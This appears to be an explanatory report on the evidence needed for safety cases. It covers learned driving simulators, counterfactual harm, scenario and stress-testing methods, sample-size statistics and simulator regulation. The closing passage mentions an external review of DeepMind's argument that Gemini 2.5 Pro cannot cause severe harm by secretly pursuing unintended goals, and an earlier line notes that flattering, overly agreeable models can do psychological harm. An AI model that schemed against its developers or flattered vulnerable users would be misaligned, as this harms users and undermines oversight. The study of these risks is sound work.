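Vouch's most specific tests rely on written rules, which don't exist for how pedestrians or lonely people behave. Some simpler tests still apply, such as checking that changing an action affects later events but not earlier ones. The icy-road simulator would pass such a test because harder braking changes its predicted stopping distance, even though it predicts the wrong change.

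### The same outcomes with different harm

A randomized experiment would correct the icy-road simulator, because random assignment doesn't depend on the ice. But even a perfect experiment can't show how many people an intervention harms, if harm means that a person would have done better under the alternative.

*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (Qi and Xiong, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated patients. Each patient receives treatment A or B and then reaches one of three intermediate health states, which are equally likely under both treatments. All patients then receive the same care, and half of those in each state have a bad outcome. The question is how many patients would be harmed by switching from B to A, meaning they would have a bad outcome under A but not under B.

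In one model, half of the patients would have a bad outcome whichever state they reached, and the other half would never have one. The treatment can change a patient's state but not the outcome, so switching treatment harms nobody.

In the other model, a patient who would reach state 1 under A would reach state 2 under B. A patient who would reach state 2 under A would reach state 3 under B, and one who would reach state 3 under A would reach state 1 under B. Each patient would have a bad outcome in one or two of the three states, and the six possible patterns are equally likely. The table shows the outcomes for patients who would reach state 1 under A and state 2 under B.

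| States in which the outcome would be bad | Outcome under A | Outcome under B | Effect of switching from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Good | Harm |
| 2 | Good | Bad | Benefit |
| 3 | Good | Good | None |
| 1 and 2 | Bad | Bad | None |
| 1 and 3 | Bad | Good | Harm |
| 2 and 3 | Good | Bad | Benefit |

Switching harms a third of these patients and helps another third. The same is true of the other patients, so the model implies that switching harms a third of everyone.

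Outcome data can't distinguish the models because both give every combination of state and outcome a probability of one sixth under either treatment. A trial records each patient's outcome under only one treatment, so both models predict the same results for a trial of any size. Giving a patient both treatments in turn doesn't distinguish the models without further assumptions, because the first treatment may change how the patient responds to the second.

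In this example, switching can harm at most one third of patients if the chance events before and after the intermediate state are independent and the treatment affects the outcome only through that state. Without these assumptions, it could harm up to half. Qi and Xiong also examined two public clinical simulators, where their method gave no tighter limits on harm than a simpler calculation. Their example proves that the ambiguity can be large but does not establish that it usually is.

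*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) gives a similar example with outcomes on a scale. Two simulators agree that a treatment raises the average score from 5 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. One assumes that people who would do well with the treatment also tend to do well without it, and implies that the treatment harms 13% of people. The other assumes that they tend to do badly without it, and implies that it harms 39%. Laudy puts the maximum at about 40%, but this holds only if the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. Without that assumption, the same data allow the treatment to harm up to about 80% of people, if most lose a little and a few gain a lot.

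A developer might try to count the people a treatment harms by simulating each person twice, with and without it, using the same random numbers in both runs. The resulting count depends on how the program uses those numbers, which the developer can't check against outcome data.

The ambiguity is small when bad outcomes are rare. The share of people harmed is at least the increase in the rate of bad outcomes and at most the rate under the new treatment. Suppose a randomized trial finds that 10% of users deteriorate seriously with the emotional-support chatbot and 1% without it. The chatbot then caused serious deterioration in 9% to 10% of users. In the patient example, where the rate is 50% under both treatments, the range is 0% to 50%.

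### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues order their five levels of evidence for learned simulators so that a simulator must satisfy each level before moving to the next. The table shows which parts they have tested on Vista and Epona.

| Level | Evidence required | Tested on the two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Generation quality | The video is coherent and stable compared with real footage | Yes |
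| 1. Action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | Yes |
| 2. Envelope-declared | The developer declares the valid conditions and length of rollout, reactions within them match real ones, and the simulator detects and refuses other inputs | Length of rollout only |
| 3. Failure-attributable | Failures outside the declared conditions are recognizable, and investigators can separate the simulator's failures from those of the tested system | No |
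| 4. Verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated results correlate with real ones within the declared conditions | No |

Vista scored better than Epona on both measures of video quality, with 151 against 159 on the standard one, where lower is better. Epona was better at simulating the manoeuvres that the researchers requested in 400 clips. It carried out the right one of eight manoeuvres 54% of the time and Vista 33%, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Epona's simulated path was on average 2.4 metres from the requested one, and Vista's was 4.6 metres from it. Epona's average error stayed below half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's.

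Both models passed level 1, which only requires a model to follow instructions significantly more often than chance. Vista passed even though it carried out the wrong manoeuvre in two-thirds of cases. A safety test is of little use if the simulated car usually does something other than what the driving software chose, so level 1 needs a stricter threshold.

Oefinger and colleagues have not yet compared either model's reactions with measured physical behaviour or tested whether a model can recognize and refuse unfamiliar inputs. They also leave open whether the five levels are in the right order and whether together they are sufficient.

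None of the levels explicitly requires a search for omitted outcomes. A simulator that never produces a crash can pass level 0, because the real footage used for comparison contains hardly any crashes. Level 1 doesn't detect the omission either, since Vista passed it but produced only 9 of the 100 collisions in the dashcam test.

Level 2 would catch some omissions if the comparison with real behaviour included the right cases. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is less likely to help. Oefinger and colleagues rightly warn that a simulator is unreliable for actions drivers rarely took, but hard braking accounts for half of the recorded stops in the icy-road example. The simulator's inputs also don't show ice, so neither the action nor the scene would be flagged as unusual.

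Level 3 has a better chance because it calls for comparing the simulator with records of real failures. Developers could start rollouts shortly before those failures and check whether the simulator reproduces them, as in the dashcam test. This works only for failures that somebody recorded.

Level 4 can miss an omitted outcome even though it uses real results. Suppose three driving programs crash on 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated trips, and ice, which the simulator leaves out, raises the real rates to 2%, 3% and 4%. The simulated and real rates correlate perfectly, but the safest program's simulated rate is only half its real rate. Comparing the rates directly would reveal the difference, if the real trips include icy roads.

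The choice of real trips matters because the people who design a test can overlook the same factors that the simulator omits. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a simulator may have the same omissions as the system it tests, a particular concern when both come from one foundation model, as at Waymo. It recommends that test reports name the reference they use as the truth and state which aspects of reality it doesn't represent. For the braking test, the report would have to state that the simulator has no data on the road surface.

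## Scenario methods for uncertain hidden causes

Developers can sometimes name a hidden cause without knowing how common it is. The developer of the emotional-support chatbot may suspect that it harms users who have nobody else to talk to, but not know how many such users there are. A simulator might predict what happens to isolated users and to everyone else, but the developer wouldn't know how much weight to give each result.

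Central banks have the same difficulty with the economy. In April 2025, the Bank of Canada considered US trade policy too uncertain for a single forecast, so it published two possible courses for the economy and gave no probabilities. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes this decision and calls such conditions deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers can't agree on how a system works, which outcomes are relevant or how likely each one is.

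### Scenarios, forecasts and random samples

A scenario describes what would happen under stated conditions, but not how likely those conditions are. When a hidden cause divides the outcomes into groups, a set of scenarios gives the distribution of outcomes within each group. A full forecast also gives each group's share of the mixture.

A set of scenarios also differs from a random sample of rollouts. If 200 of 10,000 rollouts end in a crash, the probability of a crash in the simulator is about 2%. If two of ten scenarios end in a crash, we can't infer a probability from that count, because people chose which scenarios to write. Averaging the ten scenarios treats those choices as probabilities.

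### A harmed group of unknown size

Suppose the chatbot's developer knows that distress falls by 3 points among most users and rises by 27 among isolated ones, but doesn't know the share of isolated users, p. The average change is then

−3(1 − p) + 27p = −3 + 30p

The average change stays below zero until p reaches 10%. If the developer also promises that no more than 1% of users will get seriously worse, it breaks that promise once p exceeds 1%. At that threshold, users still improve by 2.7 points on average.

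| Share of isolated users | Average change | Average distress falls? | At most 1% harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −2.85 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | −1.5 | Yes | No |
| 15% | +1.5 | No | No |

To judge either claim, the developer only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, which a survey could show. If the survey finds no isolated people among 299 randomly chosen users, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below 1%. For the 10% threshold, 29 users are enough. Both figures assume that isolated people answer surveys as readily as everyone else, which may well be false.

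### Scenario planning

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without trying to forecast it, according to *Polyscene* (2026), which presents software that automates part of the work. Analysts usually do it in a workshop:

- A small group of experts lists the forces that could change the future.
- They often pick the two forces they consider most uncertain.
- They combine two versions of each force into four themes.
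- They write a story for each theme that explains how present conditions could lead to it.

The chatbot's developer might choose values for the share of isolated users and the strength of their reaction. The table shows the average change in distress for each combination, assuming everyone else still improves by 3 points.

| | Isolated users get worse by 5 points | Isolated users get worse by 27 points |
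|---|---|---|
| 1% of users are isolated | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| 20% of users are isolated | −1.4 | +3.0 |

The stories can be more useful than the numbers. To explain how the share could reach 20%, the group might imagine that the company advertises to people who live alone, or that a local helpline closes and its callers switch to the chatbot. The company controls its advertising, so the developer can act on the first story without knowing its probability. The company does not control whether the helpline closes, but the developer can watch for it.

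### Financial stress tests

A financial stress test applies a severe scenario to a bank and calculates whether the bank would still have enough capital, which is its own money and absorbs its losses. Adrian and colleagues trace the practice to the International Monetary Fund in the late 1990s. Most major jurisdictions made it compulsory after the 2008 financial crisis. In simplified form, a test has three steps:

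- The supervisor specifies a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices.
- The bank estimates its losses. Suppose it has £100 of loans and £8 of capital, and borrowers fail to repay £4.
- The supervisor compares the remaining capital with the legal minimum. The bank now has £4 of capital for £96 of loans, or 4.2%. If the minimum is 5%, it is £0.80 short.

A bank's shortfall in a stress test is the same whether the assumed recession has a 1% or a 10% chance of happening. Because supervisors choose severe conditions, the share of banks that fail a test doesn't estimate the share that will fail in reality.

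Reverse stress testing starts from the failure and works back to its causes. This bank breaks the 5% rule once it loses more than about £3.16, so its staff would look for events that could cause a loss that large. The calculation with the chatbot's 1% limit also works backwards, from exceeding the limit to the share of isolated users that would cause it.

Testing one cause at a time can make a system look safer than it is. In *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios*, Lissona and Ruiz (2025) studied Germany, France, Italy and Spain. They searched about 3,000 combinations of economic and financial conditions, all equally extreme by their statistical model, for the one with the worst outlook, defined by the growth rate that an economy would fall below 5% of the time. When they stressed only the economic conditions and left the financial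 ones at their average, they underestimated the danger. Even very large shocks to one sector did not reproduce the effect of stress in both.

The result also depends on the model used to work out the consequences. In *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025) ran some of the assumptions in the Federal Reserve's stress tests through linear and nonlinear models. In a linear model, doubling a shock doubles its effect, and a good shock has the opposite effect of an equally large bad one. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer conclude that departures from this pattern are important in the US economy. The indebted investment funds described earlier are an example of such a departure. Price falls of 1% and 2% force nobody to sell, so a linear model fitted to such falls would predict that a 3% fall stops at 3%, but in the example it reaches about 16%.

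### Storylines in climate science

A storyline is one physically self-consistent course of events, either real or plausible. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) set out the approach in *Storylines*. They assign no probability to a storyline and focus on what drives the events.

The main example is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front arrived on 8 October, and two days of northerly winds brought heavy snow. On 10 October, a warm front followed with a narrow band of very moist air. Rain fell on the fresh snow and melted it, and the combined water caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Slopes facing south-east received more than three times as much rain and snow as those facing north-west. Weather models had not forecast the event because they did not represent a small air circulation inside the valley. A storyline based on the real event includes the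 flood, which would have been absent from a sample of any size from those models.

To extend a storyline into the future, researchers can simulate a past event twice. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* describes running a detailed regional model with the conditions of the day, then adding the average effect of climate change to those conditions and running it again. The difference between the runs shows how warming would alter the event. *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning* (2026) explains that such studies hold the large-scale winds fixed because scientists are unsure how climate change will affect them and assume that the same pattern could occur in a different climate. The comparison therefore can't show how often the event will happen.

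Working through the physics can also reveal opposing effects. Shepherd and colleagues expect events like the Swiss flood to become less likely in autumn and more likely in winter. Frozen winter ground would absorb less water, which makes flooding worse, but colder snow needs more heat to melt, which makes flooding milder.

Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information*, argues against averaging climate models that disagree. Some models predict that the winter jet stream over Europe will strengthen and others that it will weaken, so their average shows little change, although every model predicts a substantial change somewhere. Shepherd compares this average to the mean of a distribution with two peaks, a value that may be physically impossible.

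The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with the weather on a given day, and researchers can estimate the probabilities from past data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about a question with only one true answer, such as how the jet stream responds to warming. Shepherd holds that any probability for epistemic uncertainty is subjective, and prefers several storylines without probabilities.

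In the chatbot example, whether the next user is isolated is a matter of chance, but the share of isolated users is a fixed number that the developer doesn't know. Suppose the developer considers shares of 1% and 19% equally plausible. The average change is −2.7 points in one case and +2.7 in the other. Averaging the two gives zero, which is wrong in both cases. This is the same error as averaging across users, but made across possible populations.

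### Robust decision making

Workshops, stress tests and storylines usually cover a handful of cases. Robust decision making covers thousands. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts proceed as follows:

- They agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available plans, the uncertain conditions and a model that connects them.
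- They run each plan under many combinations of conditions.
- They search the results for the conditions under which a plan fails.
- They compare the plans, change them to remove weaknesses and repeat the process.

Scenario discovery is the search for failure conditions. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) describes the usual algorithm, PRIM. Analysts choose a range for each condition, draw combinations evenly from these ranges, and mark the simulation runs that fail. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting off a small share of the runs at the top or bottom of each range, and keeps the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. It repeats this until few runs remain, and an expert chooses among the resulting boxes.

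Two measures describe how well a box captures the failures:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

Suppose the chatbot's developer makes 1,000 runs. The share of isolated users varies from 0% to 20%. Within each run, every isolated user's distress rises by the same amount, between 0 and 40 points, and everyone else's falls by 3 points. A run fails if average distress rises, which happens in about 305 runs. The box where more than 10% of users are isolated and their distress rises by more than 20 points contains about 250 runs, of which about 238 fail. Its coverage is 238 ÷ 305 = 78%, and its density is 238 ÷ 250 = 95%. A larger box would contain more failures but also more successes.

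The box also depends on what counts as a failure. If the plan fails when more than 1% of users get worse by more than 20 points, about 475 runs fail. The box "more than 1% isolated and worse by more than 20 points" then has 100% coverage and density. A developer who searched only for combinations that worsen the average would miss many that break the 1% limit.

Neither measure is a real-world probability, because the developer spread the runs evenly over ranges chosen in advance. If the share of isolated users varied from 0% to 40% instead, the proportion of runs with a worse average would rise from 31% to 56%, even though the real users would be the same.

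High density can also require a complicated description. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, uses 882 runs, 89 of which are of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But it sets limits on six conditions at once, which makes it hard to explain or monitor.

With few runs, PRIM can find a very different box each time. Arzamasov trained a second model on the available runs and used it to label many new combinations for PRIM. This reduced the number of simulations needed by 75% on average. But a safety case that uses this method depends on another learned model, which can miss a rare failure that the simulator would have produced.

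A developer who knows when the chatbot fails can look for a plan that does reasonably well under all the conditions considered. Suppose a safeguard refers isolated users to human help, so that their distress doesn't change, but everyone else improves by 2.7 points instead of 3. If no users are isolated, the safeguard reduces the average improvement by 0.3 points. If 20% are isolated, average distress falls by 2.2 points instead of rising by 3. The safeguard gives the better average whenever the isolated share, p, exceeds about 1.1%, and it prevents the serious harm at any value of p. A developer who doesn't know where p lies between 0% and 20% has good reason to choose it.

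### Scenario Synthesis

All these methods can leave out an important danger. Scenario Synthesis is a method for checking a set of scenarios against a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities of all outcomes according to some other source. Adrian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the growth forecasts with several peaks, turn each scenario into a distribution pⱼ(y) and combine them in a mixture:

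f(y) = α₀p₀(y) + α₁p₁(y) + …

Here p₀ is the bank's main forecast, or baseline. A computer chooses the weights α that bring the mixture as close as possible to the reference p(y), mainly by maximizing

∫ f(y)p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

This equals 0.5 when the two distributions are identical and is less when they differ. If no choice of weights gives a good match, the scenarios leave out something the reference includes.

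Adrian and colleagues applied the method to scenarios Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007, the month the recession began. Growth over the following year was 1.3% in the baseline and −0.4% in the worst scenario, a credit crunch. They used two references. New York Fed staff had given shrinking output a 25% chance, and professional forecasters in a survey had given it 7%. For comparison, they also examined the calmer conditions of December 2018. The table shows how well the scenarios matched each reference, where 100% is a perfect match.

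| Scenarios | Reference | Baseline alone | Best mixture | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | New York Fed staff | 58% | 69% | Deep downturns |
| December 2007 | Survey of forecasters | 61% | 75% | Strong growth |
| December 2018 | New York Fed statistical model | 91% | 96% | Small |

The staff had considered a credit crunch, but their version was milder than both the New York Fed's assessment and the recession that followed. Adrian and colleagues attribute this mildness partly to the model behind every scenario, which lacked the forced sales and bank runs that amplify a crisis. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025), the first paper on the method, also found that the scenarios for 2008 understated the probability of bad outcomes.

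Part of the measured gap may come from the method. The staff had published only one growth path for each scenario, so Adrian and colleagues gave every scenario the same spread as the baseline. Wider distributions might have matched the New York Fed's assessment better.

The weights are also easy to misread as probabilities. The credit crunch, the baseline and two optimistic scenarios each received a weight of 24% under the New York Fed's reference, because the method doesn't allow any scenario to outweigh the baseline. Adrian and colleagues warn that a weight measures only how much a scenario helps to match the reference. It is a probability only if all the distributions come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping.

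The method can reveal a missing danger only if the reference includes it. The 2007 scenarios seemed to need more optimism when compared with the survey of forecasters. A developer who used a simulator's own rollouts as the reference would likewise miss any danger the simulator omits. For the chatbot, follow-up scores from real users would be a better reference.

Even with a good reference, the overall score barely drops when the scenarios omit a small group. If the chatbot's scenarios match the improving users perfectly but omit a harmed group of 10%, the score is 0.9 ÷ 1.9 = 0.474, against a maximum of 0.5. If the harmed group is 1%, the score is 0.4975. Developers therefore need to examine where the two distributions differ, as Adrian and colleagues recommend. They can then write a scenario for the missing outcomes and repeat the comparison. Adding an artificial scenario with a very wide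 spread also improves the match, but it doesn't explain what could go wrong.

Other central banks have begun to use the method. In April 2026, the Bank of England replaced its baseline with three scenarios because of an energy shock in the Middle East. A team at the bank found that a mixture of the three captured about 87% of the three-year-ahead inflation risk in a reference survey. Matching several quantities at once is harder. When Adrian and colleagues considered growth and inflation jointly, the match for December 2018 fell from 96% to 80%.

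### The lack of probabilities

The most common objection to scenarios is that a policymaker who sees a frightening one can't tell from it alone whether it is likely enough to justify a response. The objection is strong when the response has serious drawbacks. Withdrawing the chatbot would protect isolated users but deprive everyone else of an improvement, so the developer needs at least a rough idea of p. The objection is weaker when a response has few drawbacks or works under all plausible conditions, as with the referral to human help.

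Scenarios can also become part of a probability estimate later. *Reconciling risk-based and storyline attribution with Bayes theorem* (2024) treats a storyline as a statement about what happens given certain conditions. If researchers learn how likely those conditions are, they can multiply that probability by the probability of the outcome given the conditions. A developer who has already estimated the harm to isolated users needs only their share of all users to complete the forecast.

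A probability forecast, by contrast, may show that the risk of a recession has risen without explaining why, which gives decision-makers little idea of how to respond. Former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke made a similar criticism of the Bank of England's forecast charts in 2024 and recommended more use of scenarios.

### The limits of imagination

Scenarios also depend on what the people who write them can imagine, and a workshop that selects two forces leaves out all the others. Adrian and colleagues note that central banks usually have no formal rule for adding or dropping a scenario, so a change in the set may reflect a change in the economy or only in the staff's judgement.

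Software can widen the search. *Polyscene* generates a scenario for every combination of listed events that it can reach within a computing budget, and analysts can rerun it when conditions change, which is impractical with a workshop. Robust decision making also finds combinations that experts might overlook. But software can combine only the events and conditions people give it. *WhatIf* defines deep uncertainty to include cases where people can't list the relevant variables in advance, and searching a fixed list doesn't solve that problem.

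Records of real incidents are a partial remedy because they can include events that no one had imagined. The Swiss flood involved a local air current that the forecasting models lacked. A chatbot developer could similarly build scenarios from complaints and crisis reports, although these would still miss people who suffer without telling anyone.

### Vivid stories and real decisions

A detailed story can make an unlikely event seem probable. Shepherd and colleagues discuss the underlying tendency, availability bias, which leads people to overestimate a danger they have recently experienced and underestimate one they haven't. They see this as a reason to use storylines, since a concrete account can make an unfamiliar danger easier to take seriously. That is a reasonable defence when people would otherwise ignore the danger, but people still need frequency data, where available, to judge whether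 the story has made them worry too much.

There is little evidence that scenario exercises improve decisions. Adrian and colleagues cite a survey of 25 central banks in which the share using scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025. This shows that the method is popular, but not that the banks made better decisions. *WhatIf* reports that decision-makers have often been slow to adopt scenario tools because the tools don't fit how experts reason.

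New York's experience with Hurricane Sandy in 2012 is more informative. Official reports had warned since 1995 that a hurricane could flood the city's transport system, and later studies simulated specific storms and their effects on the subway. Shepherd and colleagues describe two different responses to these warnings. In 2009, the city opened a new subway station at South Ferry, on the southern tip of Manhattan, for about $550 million. It had no substantial flood protection, although the 1995 report had identified the old station next to it as at high risk. The new station flooded during Sandy and did not reopen until 2017, after repairs that cost about as much as building it.

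Before the storm arrived, however, the transit authority removed signal equipment from tunnels it expected to flood. Most of the subway was running again within a week, and Shepherd and colleagues suggest that it could otherwise have taken a month. Nobody can know what the authority would have done without the studies, so this is weak evidence of their effect. It fits a wider pattern that Shepherd and colleagues see, in which advance warnings lead to cheap emergency measures more readily than to expensive construction.

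## What a safety case should claim and the evidence it needs

The developer of the emotional-support chatbot claimed that it does not worsen users' distress and cited an average change of zero. That average could be zero whether the chatbot harms nobody or harms a tenth of its users. More rollouts won't settle which is true, because the claim doesn't specify whose distress must not rise, by how much, or how often.

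### Claims about outcomes, groups and joint failure

The developer can replace the average with three narrower claims:

- At most 1% of users get worse by more than 20 points during the period of use.
- The same limit holds separately for users who have nobody else to talk to, and for every other group the developer names.
- In at most 1% of weeks do more than 5% of conversations contain a reply that fails the safety check.

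These claims and their limits are illustrative and do not come from a regulation or a published proposal. If Y is a user's change in distress, G is the user's group and F is the share of conversations with a failing reply in a given week, they are:

P(Y > 20) ≤ 0.01

P(Y > 20 | G = g) ≤ 0.01 for every named group g

P(F > 0.05) ≤ 0.01

If the named groups cover every user, the group claim implies the claim about all users. The reverse doesn't hold, because a group's rate can be as high as the overall rate divided by the group's share. If 1% of users get seriously worse and all of them belong to a group that makes up 10% of users, that group's rate is 10%. The overall claim is still worth making, since it gives some protection to groups that nobody thought to name. Neither claim limits joint failure, because a faulty update could make the chatbot dismissive towards everyone for a week without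 pushing many people past 20 points.

The first two claims are stricter than they need to be because they count everyone who gets seriously worse, whether or not the chatbot is the cause. If 1% of users would have got seriously worse anyway, even a harmless chatbot could fail, and the developer would need a randomized comparison group to show that the chatbot wasn't the cause.

### How many real users a claim needs

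If a share p of users get seriously worse, the probability that n randomly chosen users include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 4.9%, so about one in twenty tests of 300 people would include no one from the harmed 1%.

The same formula gives an upper bound after a test in which nobody got seriously worse. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

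p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is higher if some users did get worse.

| Users who got seriously worse | 95% upper bound on the rate | Users needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | about 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | about 630 |

A test that allows no cases often fails good systems. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one case among 300 users. Following 475 users and allowing one case lowers the chance of failing to 8%. The developer has to fix the number of users in advance, since adding users after a bad result until the bound looks acceptable would let unsafe chatbots through more than 5% of the time.

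Every group needs its own sample. If 10% of users are isolated, the developer has to recruit about 3,000 people at random to get 300 isolated ones, or recruit isolated users specifically. Testing many groups also gives an unsafe system more chances to pass in at least one by luck. With 20 groups whose true rates are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep that chance at about 5%, the developer needs roughly 600 users per group with no cases.

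The number of users hardly matters for estimating the rate of joint failure. A million people using the chatbot for ten weeks provide only ten observations of whether a widespread failure occurs in a week. Ten weeks without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in up to 26% of weeks. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take nearly six years without one.

Simulated runs do not reduce the amount of real-world data needed, because they only make the simulator's own rate of serious cases more certain. If data from 300 real users put the upper bound on the real rate at 1%, it stays at 1% even after ten million simulated runs without a serious case.

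### Correcting a simulator with human data

Following real people is slow, so developers have a reason to look for ways to replace some of them with a simulator. Many researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in one setting and then treat them as interchangeable in another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this can't rule out systematic bias, because even small errors may depend on the characteristic under study. The paper cites a demonstration in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

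Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller human sample to correct the simulator. Applied to the chatbot, the developer runs the simulator on many user profiles, follows a smaller number of real users, and runs the simulator on those users' profiles as well. Then:

corrected share harmed = simulator's share over all profiles + (real share − simulator's share) among the real users

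Suppose the simulator predicts that 2% of 100,000 profiles will get seriously worse. Of 1,000 real users, 10% got seriously worse, but the simulator predicted 2.2% for them. Adding the difference to the first prediction gives a corrected share of 2% + (10% − 2.2%) = 9.8%. This correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however poor the simulator is, as long as the profiles and the real users come from the same population and neither set was in the simulator's training data.

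The corrected figure is only slightly more certain than the human data alone. A refined version of the method scales the simulator's contribution up or down to make the result as precise as possible. For an average or a share, the n real users are then worth

n ÷ (1 − ρ² × N ÷ (N + n))

real users, where N is the number of simulated profiles and ρ is the correlation between predicted and real outcomes. With a correlation of 0.2, about what the digital twins achieved, 1,000 people are worth at most 1,042, no matter how many profiles the developer simulates. To double the value of the human sample, the correlation would have to exceed 0.7. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains in practice. In one study of moral dilemmas, 100,000 simulated decisions raised the value of 10,000 human ones to at most 11,275.

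Even this gain disappears when the cause of the outcome is hidden from the simulator. If the chatbot's simulator has no data on which users are isolated, it predicts about the same probability of getting worse for everyone. Its predictions then have almost no correlation with who actually gets worse, and calibration just returns the human average.

Calibration also can't recover a group that is missing from the human sample. Suppose isolated people make up 10% of users and all get seriously worse, but none of them volunteer for the study. None of the 1,000 volunteers get seriously worse, while the simulator predicts that 2% of them will, and predicts the same share for the 100,000 profiles. The corrected share is 2% + (0% − 2%) = 0%. The correction lowers the estimate from 2% to 0%, even though at least 10% of users get seriously worse.

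Reweighting can help if a few isolated people volunteer, but not if none do. If only 5 of 1,000 volunteers are isolated, instead of the expected 100, the developer can count each of them about 20 times, though the estimate then depends heavily on five people.

Hullman and colleagues raise the more practical concern that a developer who has followed enough people to measure the simulator's bias reliably may already have enough data to answer the question without the simulator.

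### What regulators require of simulators

The most detailed public rules on simulated evidence concern automated driving. The regulation the UN forum adopted in June 2026 is now UN Regulation 185, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2026). UN News reports that it requires manufacturers to have audited safety management over the whole life of a driving system. Manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service and show that their virtual tools are credible. The United States takes part through a parallel global technical regulation. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in the underlying agreement decides whether to adopt all or part of the text.

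More detail is available on the January 2026 draft than on the final text. The draft called for a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Elliot London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, lists what it asked of simulators. As London explains in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, manufacturers had to:

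- describe each set of simulation tools, including its scope, assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty;
- give numerical estimates of its error;
- explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

The draft asked for quality in proportion to the risk and set no minimum accuracy. rFpro sells simulators and gains from strict rules, but other accounts describe the same general approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that authorities could demand further tests. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group saying in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. That guidance, which includes a framework for judging simulations, was still in preparation, with a revision due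 in September. Two weeks before the vote, UNECE's *ADS* (2026) proposed a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

Older rules address similar issues. UNECE's Regulation 171, on driver assistance systems, has an annex of principles for judging virtual tools. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles sets criteria for accepting virtual results, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on how to carry out such an assessment.

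In 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on computer models used in applications to sell medical devices. It builds on an engineering standard, ASME V&V 40, under which a model needs more evidence when it has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm. The guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles, but not models that learn from data.

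None of the accounts of the UN rules by London, NHTSA or UNECE mentions a search for outcomes that a learned simulator omits. Two of the duties in those rules could still expose an omission. Manufacturers must explain every discrepancy, so if the real tests include a crash that the simulator never produces, they will have to explain it. They must also list limitations, which can include the omissions they know about. But a comparison with a few hundred uneventful drives would satisfy both duties without revealing any omissions.

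The task is much easier for a simulator built from rules, as London's examples also show. rFpro checks its simulated light and fog against physical theory, but no comparable theory exists for how a pedestrian decides to step off the kerb.

### What reviewers found in AI safety cases

Frontier AI developers have no comparable rules for what a safety case must contain. Feakins and colleagues describe the lack of agreed safety requirements as one of the hardest problems in the field. Without them, developers choose which harms to cover. Some published frameworks count only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues object that a flattering, overly agreeable model could do psychological harm well below that threshold. Such a framework would not cover harm to the chatbot's isolated users.

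They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticized safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and would rather developers collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They recommend recording it in a hazard log, which lists each known danger and what the developer has done about it. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes an argument that covers the whole system instead of the model alone.

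An outside team tested a real case against such standards. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

- To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
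- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

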